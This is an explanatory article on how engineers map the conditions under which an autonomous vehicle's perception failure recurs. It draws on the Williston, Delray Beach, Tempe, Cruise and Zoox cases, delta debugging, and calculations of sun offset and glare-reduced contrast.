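# How to determine which nearby conditions still trigger an autonomous vehicle's perception failure

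## What it means for a failure to have limits

An automated vehicle steers and brakes according to what its sensors and software detect on the road. In a perception failure, the software misses an object, mislabels it, misplaces it, or loses track of it. Such failures rarely happen under all conditions. A car that misses a trailer against a low sun may detect the same trailer an hour later, when the sun has moved, and may detect a darker trailer under the same low sun. The limits of a failure are the boundaries of the conditions under which it recurs. Engineers need to know these limits to repair the software, and makers and regulators need to know them to decide where the car may drive in the meantime.

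In an invented example, a car with one forward-facing camera drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) along a straight country road. Ahead, a lorry pulls a pale trailer across the road. The sun is low and almost directly behind the trailer, so the side facing the camera is in shade. Because that side is pale, it is only a little darker than the sky around it, and stray light in the lens (veiling glare) reduces the difference further. The car brakes far too late, although no component has malfunctioned.

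### From the image to the brakes

Most automated vehicles process information in a sequence of stages. Singh, Hari and colleagues describe the usual sequence in *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*: sensors observe the surroundings, perception software finds objects in the sensor data, prediction software estimates where the moving objects will go, a planner computes a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Perception outputs a world model, which is roughly a list of objects with a category, shape, position and velocity for each. The planner uses this list and not the sensor data, so a trailer missing from the list cannot cause the vehicle to brake.

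Suppose the invented car's camera takes 20 images a second, so the car travels one metre between images. A detector, usually a neural network, draws boxes around possible objects in each image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Low-scoring boxes are discarded, and this is the first step at which the trailer can be lost. In *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026) model the chance of detection as falling with the contrast between object and background. They built the model from physical relationships and engineering assumptions without calibrating it on recorded data, so it supports the direction of the effect better than any particular number. They also describe how a detector can miss a vehicle for reasons unrelated to light. Detectors produce several boxes per object and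 delete those that overlap a higher-scoring box too much, which can remove the box for a second vehicle partly behind the first. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds other causes of missed detections, including objects unlike those the network learned from and sensor data that arrive out of sync.

A tracker then links detections from one image to the next. Trackers commonly wait for several detections before they confirm an object, which keeps flickers off the list, and they delete a track after several images without a match. If the invented tracker needs three detections in a row, and the detector finds the trailer in each image with probability q, the average wait for confirmation is (1 − q³) / ((1 − q)q³) images. With q at 0.9 that is about 4 images, or 4 metres of travel. With q at 0.5 it is 14 metres, and with q at 0.2 it is 155 metres, by which time the car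 has long since reached the trailer. A gradual loss in the detector can thus become a steep one in the tracker. (The formula treats images as independent, which is generous here, since a sun that hides the trailer in one image will usually hide it in the next.)

The tracker can also compensate for a missed detection. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sudden glare that hides the vehicle ahead for a single image. Because the vehicle already has a track, the tracker very likely keeps that track going through the missed image.

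Wrong labels do harm through the later stages of software that rely on them. In March 2018 a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the software labelled her a vehicle. The label then changed several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each change the software discarded the history of her movement, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her would have required braking harder than the software's limit of 7 m/s². By design, the software therefore delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the human operator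 time to take over, and then planned a gradual slowdown. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

Based on the speeds and distances in the NTSB's timeline, the car was about 108 metres from the point of impact when its radar first detected her. This run would have passed a test that only required the car to detect *something* by the time it was 60 metres away.

An error in perception becomes a driving failure when no later stage corrects it in time and the car moves wrongly as a result. Fei and colleagues test which errors cause such failures by inserting missed detections, wrong sizes and wrong positions into a simulated car's object list and letting its control software react. Testers therefore choose the stage at which they look for failure, and they have to state which one they chose.

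### The envelope and its boundary

A failure criterion is the stated test that decides whether a run counts as a failure. It can apply at any point in the chain. Singh and colleagues apply theirs at the end, where a car is safe in a scenario if it never comes within a distance r of any other object, and r depends on the safety goal. For the invented trailer, a criterion closer to the camera is more useful. For example, a run could count as a failure if there is no confirmed track of the trailer by the time it is 60 metres away.

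Let x be a list of values, one for each condition that the tester varies, such as the sun offset (the angle between the sun and the direction the camera points), the contrast and the car's speed. Each x is a point in the condition space, which is the set of all combinations of values and has one axis per condition. Zhang and colleagues use related terms from scenario-based testing, in which a "logical scenario" gives each parameter a range and a "concrete scenario" picks one value from each range.

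For one software version, let p(x) be the probability that a run at conditions x meets the failure criterion. The failure envelope at level t is the set

E(t) = { x : p(x) ≥ t },

and its boundary is the edge of that set, where p(x) = t. The software version belongs in the definition because an update can raise or lower p(x) at any point. A tester who wants an envelope has to fix the version, the criterion, the axes and the level t, and a figure for the boundary means little if any of them is missing.

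The table gives invented results for the trailer, with everything except the sun offset held constant.

| Sun offset | Runs with no confirmed track by 60 m | Runs with no confirmed track by 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 100% | 96% |
| 5° | 99% | 60% |
| 8° | 90% | 15% |
| 11° | 70% | 3% |
| 14° | 35% | 0% |
| 17° | 10% | 0% |

With t at 50%, linear interpolation between the measured points puts the boundary just under 13° for the 60-metre criterion and just under 6° for the 30-metre one. The camera, software and sun are the same in both columns. The 30-metre envelope must lie inside the 60-metre one, because a run with no track by 30 metres had none by 60 metres either. Lowering t to 10% moves the boundaries out to 17° and about 9°.

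Braking gives the two distances their meaning. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by the hardest braking that avoiding it would have demanded while the miss lasted. For an object with no speed along the car's path, such as a trailer crossing at right angles, their equations reduce to

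a = v² / (2(R − v·t_r)),

where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t_r the delay before the brakes act. With their delay of 0.3 seconds, the invented car needs 3.7 m/s² if it starts from 60 metres and 8.3 m/s² from 30 metres. The first is firm braking. The second comes close to the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the limit of an emergency stop, and a car with the Tempe vehicle's cap of 7 m/s² would still hit the trailer at about 8 metres per second. The 60-metre envelope therefore marks where the car loses its margin, and the 30-metre envelope marks where it is close to losing the ability to stop at all.

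### Terms that lie close to it

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the maker says the system is meant to work. In ISO 21448, its standard on hazards that arise in road vehicles without a fault, the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), defines the ODD as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system "is designed to function", where "designed" means "specified". Because an ODD records what the maker specified and a failure envelope describes how the system behaves, the two can overlap. If the invented maker specified "daylight, dry road, up to 90 km/h" and left out the position of the sun, the whole low-sun envelope in the table would lie inside the ODD. Similarly, Uber's group limited testing at Tempe to 45 mph and kept the cars off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but set no restriction on lighting.

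A system also has an operating envelope, which is what its equipment can physically do. The Tempe car's lidar, a laser range-finder, reached more than 100 metres and its long-range radar up to 180 metres. Its software capped its own braking at 7 m/s², although the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road. The envelope overlaps with the ODD, since ISO counts vehicle speed, computing capability and sensing capability among the ODD's conditions. Separating capability from failure is still useful, because a system can fail at something its equipment can do. The invented car misses a trailer at 60 metres, which is well within an ordinary camera's range.

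ISO 21448 also defines a "triggering condition" as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Under the standard, the condition activates an existing weakness, such as poor detection at low contrast. (The 2022 text is still the published one; ISO opened a study of a working draft for its successor in July 2026.) For the invented car, "low sun behind a pale trailer" would be a triggering condition, and an engineer could enter it in a safety analysis after a single crash. The envelope adds how low the sun must be and how pale the trailer. The standard can accommodate this kind of gradation, since its notes allow for several conditions that build up step by step.

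"Edge case" is the loosest of these terms. Zhang and colleagues report that many writers use it interchangeably with "corner case", which ISO's earlier text reserved for combinations of normal operating parameters with a rare or unusual condition. They also report a stricter usage that keeps "edge case" for combinations that are both uncommon and novel. Both usages concern how often something occurs, which an envelope does not show. For example, a low sun ahead is common on an east–west road on clear days, so an envelope that contains it may cover a good deal of everyday driving.

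### A rare failure and an empty road

Suppose the invented car drives at the trailer 50 times under identical conditions and fails once. The failure can happen at that point, but whether the point belongs to the envelope depends on the choice of t. The best estimate of p(x) is 2%, which puts the point outside the envelope at t = 10% and inside it at t = 1%. That estimate is uncertain, because a standard 95% confidence interval for one failure in 50 runs extends from about 0.05% to nearly 11%. The interval includes both thresholds, so 50 runs may be too few to settle the answer for either.

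The 50 runs were identical only in the conditions that the tester recorded. Something else must have differed, perhaps when the shutter opened or how much dust was on the lens. p(x) averages over every condition that has no axis of its own. If dust caused the failures, adding an axis for it would replace a 2% failure probability everywhere with a small region where the car nearly always fails and a large one where it hardly ever does. A low probability can therefore reflect either a missing axis or real chance.

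In the other awkward case, the car misses the trailer at a sun offset of 5°, but the trailer clears the lane before the car arrives, and nobody else is on the road. This run is still a failure by the 60-metre criterion. ISO similarly separates the vehicle's hazardous behaviour, which is the source of a hazard, from the surrounding scenario, which contributes to whether harm follows. If a failure counted only when somebody got hurt, the envelope would depend on the traffic as well as the car, so the same software's envelope would shrink at night and grow at rush hour.

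An envelope full of harmless misses may exaggerate the danger. Kaul and colleagues scored perception errors in two public collections of recorded driving, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds for criticality. Those figures depend on the thresholds and include phantom objects as well as missed ones, and recordings cannot show how a planner would have responded. Still, they suggest that a count of misses alone is a poor guide to risk. It is better to judge each miss by the braking it would require, and to account for the chance of meeting other traffic in the separate estimate of risk.

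### When one condition is near another

Which conditions count as "near" those of a crash depends on the units we use to measure them. Suppose the invented crash happens at a sun offset of 4° and a contrast of 0.10, where contrast is the difference in brightness between object and background divided by the brightness of the background. Run A repeats it at 9° with the same contrast. Run B keeps the 4° and raises the contrast to 0.40. If we measure sun offset in degrees and contrast as a fraction, A is 5 units from the crash and B is only 0.3, so B is much nearer. If we write contrast as a percentage instead, B is 30 units away and A is nearer.

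Such a change of units doesn't alter the envelope, since a boundary at 13° is the same boundary in radians. But it does affect any statement about closeness, including "we tested everything near the crash" and "the failure extends only a little way". To compare a step in angle with a step in contrast, testers have to decide how large a step in one counts as equal to a given step in the other. A natural scale would count two steps as equal when they change the probability of failure, p(x), by the same amount, but the tests are meant to find p(x) in the first place. Testers therefore start with a provisional scale, such as the range that each condition covers within the ODD, and revise it as results come in.

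Some axes, such as the type of vehicle, have no numerical scale. *B.8 Workflows for safety engineers*, guidance from the standards body ASAM, describes how to generalise from an incident in which a car overtakes, cuts in and brakes hard. Engineers remove the constraints that nobody intended, for instance by asking whether a truck or a motorcycle could provoke the same outcome. A truck and a motorcycle may be close together for a detector that responds to outline but far apart for one that responds to size, and engineers can find out which only by testing the particular software.

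## What a single crash leaves undecided

A crash gives engineers one point in the condition space where the car has failed at least once. Failure envelopes of very different sizes and shapes can contain that point. After a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, the carmaker, its camera supplier and two federal agencies each explained why the car had not reacted to a truck, and their explanations imply different envelopes.

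### Two trucks crossing in Florida

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east near Williston at 74 mph (119 km/h) on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver is responsible for watching the road. An oncoming truck turned left across the car's lanes. The car drove under the trailer without braking, and its driver died.

In Tesla's first account, quoted by The Next Web (2016), neither the driver nor Autopilot noticed the white side of the trailer against "a brightly lit sky". A longer extract on a University of Waterloo page also mentions the trailer's high ride height, but only to explain why the car passed underneath. According to eWeek's *Tesla, Mobileye End Partnership Following Fatal Crash*, Tesla officials also said that Autopilot had difficulty distinguishing the white side of the truck from an overhead sign. A dark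 trailer would have stood out if the problem was the bright sky, but it might still have been missed if the software took a high, flat surface for a sign.

Mobileye, which supplied the chip that processed the camera's images, said in a statement published by Electrek that automatic emergency braking of that generation was designed to prevent rear-end collisions and did not cover vehicles crossing from the side. The company did not blame the paint or the sky.

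The NTSB's findings were closer to Mobileye's position. It concluded in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the car's control system had failed to identify the crossing truck and "was not designed to" do so. According to *ODI Resume* (2017), from the US vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA, the car braked automatically only if its camera and radar agreed. The camera's chip relied on a large collection of images of vehicles' rear ends, so the side of a trailer was not a "true" target for it. The radar's targets were vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. On a test track, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed or turned across its path.

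Nearly three years later, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 drove under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, also in Florida. Autopilot was on, the car again did not brake, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* allows a comparison with Williston.

| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Clear afternoon, sun high and behind the car | Clear, four minutes before civil twilight, no street lighting |
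| Object | Side of a white refrigerated semitrailer | Side of a semitrailer with marker lamps and reflective tape |
| Geometry | Truck turning left across the car's lanes | Truck crossing the car's lanes at about 11 mph |
| Car's speed | 74 mph | 69 mph |
| Surviving images | None of the crash | About six seconds of forward video |

The sky was not bright at Delray Beach. Tesla told the NTSB that the camera system "did not consistently detect and track" the truck, and that the camera and radar data never matched on an object. Tesla also said it had not designed the warning and braking systems for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speeds, so the car's speed is another possible condition.

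Both crashes involved a truck crossing ahead, but the conditions that differed between them can't be ruled out as contributors. The cars were different models, and Tesla and Mobileye had ended their partnership between the crashes, so a condition that mattered to one system need not have mattered to the other. An unlit road before dawn can also produce low contrast, because the trailer and the background are both dim. Delray Beach therefore shows that a car can miss a crossing truck without a bright sky, but not whether low contrast contributed there or whether the sky contributed at Williston.

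### From a bright sky to a cause

The argument from Tesla's first account to an envelope has four premises:

1. The trailer stood against a bright sky.
2. Because the trailer was white, it had little contrast with that sky.
3. With more contrast, the system would have detected it.
4. If more contrast would have prevented the failure, the failure will recur wherever contrast is low.

The usual conclusion is that low contrast caused the failure and that the envelope consists of low-contrast scenes.

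The trailer's background clearly changed as the car approached, which weakens the claim about the sky. According to the NTSB, the road descends towards the Williston intersection at about 2.15 percent and is nearly level just beyond it. If the camera was 1.4 metres above the road, the trailer's roof was 4.1 metres up and the slope was steady, the roof would have stayed below the camera's horizon until the car was about 125 metres away, just under four seconds before impact. Until then, the camera would have seen the trailer against road and land. At 60 metres, only about the upper half of the trailer's side would have been against the sky. The heights are assumptions and the calculation is rough.

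The contrast between a white trailer and the sky depends on the light as well as the paint. At Williston the sun was behind the car, so it lit the side of the trailer that faced the camera. In the invented example from the previous section, the sun is behind the trailer and that side is in shade. "A white trailer against a bright sky" describes both scenes, although a sunlit panel may be brighter than the sky around it and a shaded one darker. Nobody can now measure the contrast at Williston, because the images recovered from the car came from an unrelated earlier event. A witness said that sun glare was not a problem, but he was describing what a person could see from a vehicle going the other way.

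The crash can't show whether more contrast would have helped, because there was no matching run with more contrast. NHTSA's account of the design suggests that more contrast would not have helped. If the camera's chip did not treat the side of a trailer as a target, a clearer view would not have made it one. The track tests also suggest this, but they recorded whether the cars braked, not what their cameras detected, and the target was not a white trailer.

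The design explanation makes it less likely that contrast was decisive, but doesn't rule it out. The NTSB explains that, with cruise control on, the Model S could also brake for an object that its camera detected but could not classify, if the radar detected it too. The camera might have detected a trailer with stronger contrast. A system may also sometimes detect things it was not designed to detect.

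The last premise would fail even if the other three held. If a darker trailer would have saved the Williston driver, that would show only that low contrast was needed for the failure on that occasion, with a truck crossing the car's path and the car travelling at 74 mph. The car might still detect a pale van driving ahead of it in the same lane.

### Necessary, sufficient, or part of a combination

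The envelope from the previous section makes these distinctions exact. For one software version, let E(t) be the envelope at level t, and let C be the set of points where some condition holds, such as "contrast below 0.1". The condition is necessary for the failure if E(t) ⊆ C, meaning the car reaches the chosen failure probability only when the condition holds. It is sufficient if C ⊆ E(t), meaning the car reaches that probability whenever the condition holds. If it is both, C = E(t). Both claims apply only within the condition space under study, so a condition that is sufficient in daylight may not be sufficient at night.

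A single failure can't prove that a condition is necessary or sufficient for the failure, but it can disprove that the condition is necessary. If a car misses a trailer at night, a low sun is not necessary. To disprove that a condition is sufficient, engineers need cases where the condition held and the car performed well. Any ordinary drive past a pale trailer under a bright sky would be such a case, but crash investigators study the drives that went wrong and seldom have data on the others.

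Most conditions in a real failure are probably neither necessary nor sufficient. In the 1960s, the philosopher J. L. Mackie described a common pattern in which a cause is one indispensable part of a combination that suffices for the effect, though other combinations would also suffice. The NTSB attributed the Williston crash as a whole to the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which is close to this pattern. An attentive driver might have braked for the truck, and the crash would not have happened if the truck had waited.

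The same reasoning, applied to the perception failure alone, gives at least four candidate envelopes that contain the Williston crash. The table shows what each candidate predicts for two further tests under a bright sky, if it holds strictly and nothing else interferes.

| Candidate envelope | Dark trailer crossing | White trailer ahead, driving the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Any low-contrast vehicle | Detected | Missed |
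| Any crossing vehicle | Missed | Detected |
| Only low-contrast vehicles that cross | Detected | Detected |
| Any high, flat surface that resembles a sign | Missed | Missed |

The crash fits all four candidate explanations, but two tests are enough to tell them apart. An engineer who accepted the first plausible one would have no reason to run either test.

### Two recalls with stated limits

Makers of driverless cars have sometimes had to put an envelope into words. When a company in the US recalls vehicles over a safety defect, it files a "Part 573" report with NHTSA that describes the defect. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to the San Francisco robotaxi company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated city bus at about 10 mph. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) gives three conditions that together could produce the failure:

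- the car at first perceived both the front and the rear section of an articulated vehicle;
- the vehicle then moved so that its rear section completely hid the front one;
- the vehicle slowed down close to the car within a few seconds of that.

Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains how the conditions worked together. The software had detected the bus's front section and identified the bus as one that could bend. Once the front section was hidden, the software kept predicting its path and predicted that the rear would follow, even though the rear was in plain view and braking. Strictly speaking, this was a prediction error, and it arose because the object list still contained the front section after the car could no longer see it. The explanation is a good model for describing a combination of conditions because its mechanism gives a reason why each one would matter.

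To show that the case was narrow, Cruise cited more than a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind, and "extensive simulation" in which similar incidents were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. The mileage is weak evidence. The faulty code dated from 12 January 2023, so only the ten weeks of driving before the crash could have exposed it, and most of those miles probably involved no articulated bus that braked just after its front section went out of view. Cruise did not publish how often its fleet met that combination, so the failure rate is unknown. It would be 100% if the crash was the only encounter and 0.1% if there were a thousand.

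The simulations could show which nearby conditions still trigger the failure, but Cruise did not report the number of runs, the ranges tested or the failure rates. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which accompanied the filing, does not give them either. "Close" and "a few seconds" also have no numerical limits. Cruise's public account included the car's speed and the exact positions of the vehicles in the combination, but the three conditions in the filing include neither. The filing therefore covers a wider set of conditions than the public account, which is the safer way to err in a recall.

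Zoox, another robotaxi company, defined the conditions for a perception failure partly by the vehicle's speed. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox paused its driverless operations, changed the software, and recalled the earlier version on 270 vehicles. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) limits the failure to cases where a person is lying at "certain locations" right next to a vehicle that is stopped, about to set off, or moving at less than 0.5 m/s, which is slower than a walk. Under "certain rare scenarios", the vehicle may then set off without continuing to detect the person.

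Zoox gave two reasons for saying the risk does not occur at higher speeds. It said that loss of tracking is "highly unlikely" while the vehicle is moving, and that if a collision put the person there, a separate system detects the impact and alerts remote staff. The first reason concerns the failure itself, though "highly unlikely" is weaker than "does not occur". The second concerns the consequences, so it leaves p(x) unchanged if the failure criterion is "loses track of a person beside the vehicle". The impact detector also would not help someone who had tripped on the kerb, because there would be no collision to detect when they fell.

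Between 8 and 15 May, Zoox ran simulations and tests with both robotaxis and converted test cars, but its filing includes no results. Readers therefore cannot compare failure rates at 0.4 and 0.6 m/s, for example, or learn which locations are affected. It is also unclear whether a sitting or kneeling person would be safe. Zoox did not say whether the 0.5 m/s limit comes from a measured change in performance or from a speed threshold in the code. A threshold in the code would make a sharp boundary quite plausible.

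### Replaying the crash with one change

To learn more from a single crash, engineers first feed the recorded sensor data back into the same software version and check whether the failure recurs. If it doesn't, the recording lacks something that mattered, such as the exact timing of messages between computers. If it does, they change one condition and keep the others the same.

This kind of replay was not possible for the camera at Williston because no images of the crash survived. For Delray Beach, there are six seconds of video, which at 69 mph cover about 185 metres of approach. That is enough to test a criterion such as "no confirmed track by 60 metres". But the recording doesn't show how a trailer of a different colour would have looked, so engineers have to edit the images or rebuild the scene in a simulator, and they need separate evidence that the result is realistic. If the altered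 run makes the car brake earlier, the recorded images no longer match the car's position from that moment on. A criterion that applies before braking begins avoids this problem.

Each altered replay tests whether the car would still have failed if one condition had been different. If the failure disappears when engineers darken the trailer, its pale colour was necessary for the failure, given everything else on that day. For the Cruise bus collision, engineers could test the three stated conditions in separate replays by hiding the bus's front section from the start, keeping it in view throughout, or delaying the bus's braking by ten seconds. If each change on its own prevented the late reaction, all three conditions would have been necessary for that collision. Cruise may well have run similar replays, but it has not published the results.

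### What single changes miss

Two conditions interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and changing conditions one at a time can hide this. Suppose the invented car had a dusty lens on the day it missed the trailer. Suppose also that it misses trailers whenever the sun is low and either the trailer is pale or the lens is dusty. The engineers do not know this rule. The table lists every combination, with the crash in the top row.

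| Sun | Trailer | Lens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Pale | Dusty | Missed |
| High | Pale | Dusty | Detected |
| Low | Dark | Dusty | Missed |
| Low | Pale | Clean | Missed |
| Low | Dark | Clean | Detected |
| High | Dark | Dusty | Detected |
| High | Pale | Clean | Detected |
| High | Dark | Clean | Detected |

If the engineers start from the crash and change one condition at a time, they see only the first four rows. Raising the sun prevents the failure. Darkening the trailer does not, because the lens is still dusty, and cleaning the lens does not, because the trailer is still pale. Making both of these changes together prevents the failure under the same low sun, but the engineers never test that combination. They wrongly conclude that the sun alone is responsible and that colour and dust are irrelevant.

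Starting from a successful run and changing one condition at a time doesn't help. The car detects the trailer when the sun is high, the trailer is dark and the lens is clean. It still detects the trailer if engineers only lower the sun, only make the trailer pale, or only dirty the lens. From these tests, they would wrongly conclude that none of the three conditions matters.

Delta debugging avoids both mistakes by keeping a change whenever the failure still occurs after it. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed the method around 1999 to find which differences between two versions of a program, or which parts of a long input, made it fail. For a driving log, engineers list every condition that differs between the crash and a similar successful run. They divide the list in half and test each half at its crash values, with all other conditions set to their values from the successful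 run. If one half still produces the failure, they discard the other and continue. If neither does, the failure depends on conditions from both halves, so they divide the list into smaller blocks and try removing them one at a time. The search ends when removing any single remaining condition makes the failure disappear.

If one of sixteen conditions is responsible, halving the set four times isolates it. If several act together, the search takes longer, and in the worst case the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of conditions.

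In the invented case, the list is short enough for engineers to remove conditions one at a time. Raising the sun prevents the failure, so they keep the sun low. The car still fails when the trailer is dark, so they leave it dark. Cleaning the lens then prevents the failure, and the search ends with a minimal failing set of low sun and dusty lens. If the engineers had cleaned the lens before changing the trailer, they would have ended with low sun and pale trailer instead. Both answers are correct, because a minimal failing set is one combination of the listed conditions that is sufficient when the rest have their harmless values, and there may be others. To look for them, engineers can keep the lens clean and repeat the search, starting from the other crash conditions.

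Chance can also mislead the search. Suppose the car still fails in 70% of runs after the engineers remove a condition. If they make only one run, there is a 30% chance that the car does well and they keep a condition they could have dropped. If they make eleven independent runs and go by the majority, the chance of that mistake falls to about 8%. For a threshold t other than one half, they would compare the share of failures with t.

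The engineers also have to choose what replaces a condition when they remove it. In the previous section's invented results, the car had no confirmed track by 60 metres in 99% of runs at a sun offset of 5° and in 90% at 8°. If they remove the low sun by moving it from 4° to 8°, the failure will usually persist and they will discard the sun as irrelevant, but if they move it to 40°, the failure may vanish and they will keep it as a relevant condition. Delta debugging treats each condition as either present or absent, so for sun angle or contrast the engineers have to guess where the boundary lies.

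## Sun angle, contrast and appearance as measurable conditions

Engineers need to express conditions such as "low sun", "bright sky" and "pale trailer" as numbers to find the boundary of a failure. Sun angle is the easiest to quantify, because astronomers can calculate the sun's position precisely for any place and time. Contrast takes more care, since the lens and the sensor alter it before the software receives the image. Appearance is the hardest, because the same paint gives different readings in different light and on different sensors.

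### From a place and a time to a sun offset

Two angles describe the sun's position: its elevation h above the horizon, and its azimuth A, the compass bearing measured clockwise from north. They follow from the latitude φ, the date and the time. The date fixes the sun's declination δ, which is the latitude where the sun stands overhead at noon. It runs from 23.4° north in June to 23.4° south in December and is zero at the equinoxes. The time fixes the hour angle H, which grows by 15° for every hour after solar noon. Then

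sin h = sin φ · sin δ + cos φ · cos δ · cos H

cos A = (sin δ − sin h · sin φ) / (cos h · cos φ),

and in the afternoon the azimuth is 360° minus the value of A from the second formula. If the road heads in direction ψ and the camera is level, the sun offset θ is given by

cos θ = cos h · cos(A − ψ).

Glare depends on the angle between the sun and the object in the image, but for a trailer straight ahead that angle equals θ.

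Suppose the invented road runs due west at 50° north and the date is an equinox. An hour before sunset, the sun is 9.6° above the horizon on a bearing of 258°, nearly 12° to the left of the road. Together, these angles give an offset of 15°. On a road bearing 258°, the offset would then be only 9.6°. The time and the sun's elevation therefore don't determine the offset without the heading.

At an equinox the sun moves 15° an hour along an arc that ends due west. On the invented road, which is level and runs due west, the offset between the sun and the road's direction is then 15° for each hour left until sunset, at any latitude (ignoring the air's bending of light, which lifts a setting sun by about half a degree). On other dates the sun sets north or south of due west. The offset is never smaller than the sun's declination, so in late June it never drops below 23°. At 50° north, the sun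 comes within 15° of the road's direction only from about late February to the start of May and from mid-August to mid-October. On a road that points north-west, the low sun is ahead in summer.

Engineers can calculate the offset for any drive whose log records position, time and heading, whether or not the car failed. The main errors come from the log and the road. A one-minute clock error shifts the sun's calculated position by a quarter of a degree. A 2.15 percent descent, like the one at Williston, tilts the camera down by about 1.2°, which increases the angle between the camera's axis and a low sun ahead by the same amount.

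### What the lens and the sensor do to contrast

Luminance is the brightness of a surface as a camera sees it, measured in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). For a matt surface, luminance is proportional to the light that falls on it and to the share it reflects. When contrast is calculated from luminance, a negative value means that the object is darker than its background.

Sunlight that enters the lens scatters off the glass, the dust on it and the inside of the housing. Some of it lands all over the image as veiling glare, a haze that *Automatic Flare Spot Artifact Detection and Removal in Photographs* (2021) separates from the ghosts and bright spots that flare can also produce. If the haze adds the same luminance G to the object and the background, the contrast becomes

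C = (object − background) /.

Contrast is the difference between the bright and dark levels divided by their sum. Haze adds equally to both levels, so it cancels out of the difference but increases the sum, which lowers contrast. Coatings reduce the scattered light that causes haze but do not eliminate it. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) identifies plastic interiors and painted surfaces inside the camera as remaining sources, and the protective filters in front of many lenses add more.

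Because the difference survives, software can in principle subtract the haze. It usually starts from a glare spread function, which describes how the camera spreads a single point of light into a sharp peak surrounded by a wide, faint glow. It then reconstructs the clean image from the smeared one. This works only if the sensor recorded the difference, and noise and exposure both make that harder. If glare makes the background seven times as bright and the camera cuts its exposure to a seventh to compensate, the recorded difference between trailer and sky also falls to a seventh, while the random noise from counting photons stays about the same.

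Cameras commonly set exposure so that the whole image averages mid-grey. *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026) shows how this fails for a camera pointed at a driver's face. The dark roof and rear seats filled most of the frame, so the camera lengthened the exposure and the sunlit face turned white. A camera facing a low sun is likely to make the opposite error, because the bright sky shortens the exposure and leaves the shaded side of a trailer dark.

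Dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest luminance a sensor can capture at once, limits how well any exposure can work. It is usually given in decibels, where 60 dB is 1,000 to 1 and 120 dB is a million to 1. *Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021) gives a low sun at dusk or dawn as an example of a scene with a very wide range. Suppose a sensor reports brightness in 255 equal steps, and a trailer at 6,000 cd/m² stands against a sky at 8,000 cd/m². If the scale tops out at 5,000 cd/m², both register as pure white and the sensor can't distinguish them. If the scale extends to 1,000,000 cd/m² to include the glow around the sun, each step covers about 3,900 cd/m², so the trailer and sky are only about half a step apart. Automotive sensors have more steps and space them unevenly, which helps, but even high-dynamic-range cameras can fail to capture a scene's full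 range.

Testers therefore have to say whether they measure contrast in the scene or in the image. Scene contrast depends on the trailer, the sky and the light, and testers can measure it at the roadside with a luminance meter. Image contrast also depends on glare and exposure, so it changes whenever the sun offset does. If testers plot failures against sun offset and image contrast, the two axes partly measure the same thing.

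### A worked window for the invented trailer

The figures that follow are again invented, chosen for easy arithmetic, and do not match the earlier invented test results. The shaded side of the pale trailer has a luminance of 6,000 cd/m² and the sky behind it 8,000, so its contrast without glare is −0.25. Let the glare be

G = 1,200,000 / θ²,

with θ in degrees. Lighting engineers use a formula of the same shape for glare in the human eye. Suppose the detector finds the trailer only if the contrast is at least 0.15 in size, whether the trailer is lighter or darker than the sky. The boundary is then where

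2,000 / (8,000 + G) = 0.15,

which gives G ≈ 5,333 and θ = 15°. The car misses the trailer at every smaller offset. On the road due west at an equinox, this window is the last hour before sunset.

To convert that into clock time, engineers must correct for the road's longitude and for the sun's uneven progress through the year. If the road lies 5° west of the meridian that sets its time zone, the window runs from about 17:27 to 18:27 in March. In September it runs from about 17:13 to 18:13, or an hour later where summer time applies.

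The same calculation for other trailers gives the following windows.

| Luminance of trailer (cd/m²) | Contrast without glare | Car misses it at offsets below | Window before sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.75 | 6.1° | 24 minutes |
| 6,000 | −0.25 | 15° | 60 minutes |
| 9,000 | +0.125 | every offset | no limit |
| 12,000 | +0.50 | 8.0° | 32 minutes |

The trailer at 2,000 cd/m², whose dark paint reflects a third as much light as the pale paint of the one at 6,000, has a much shorter window. The trailer at 9,000 could have the same pale paint but receive 50% more light, perhaps from a bright cloud behind the car. It never reaches the contrast that the detector needs, even without glare. The same is true of any trailer between 6,800 and 9,200. Trailers are hardest to detect when their luminance is close to the background's, so the one at 12,000 has a shorter window than the one at 6,000.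 An engineer who tested only the trailers at 2,000 and 6,000 might wrongly conclude that paler trailers are always worse.

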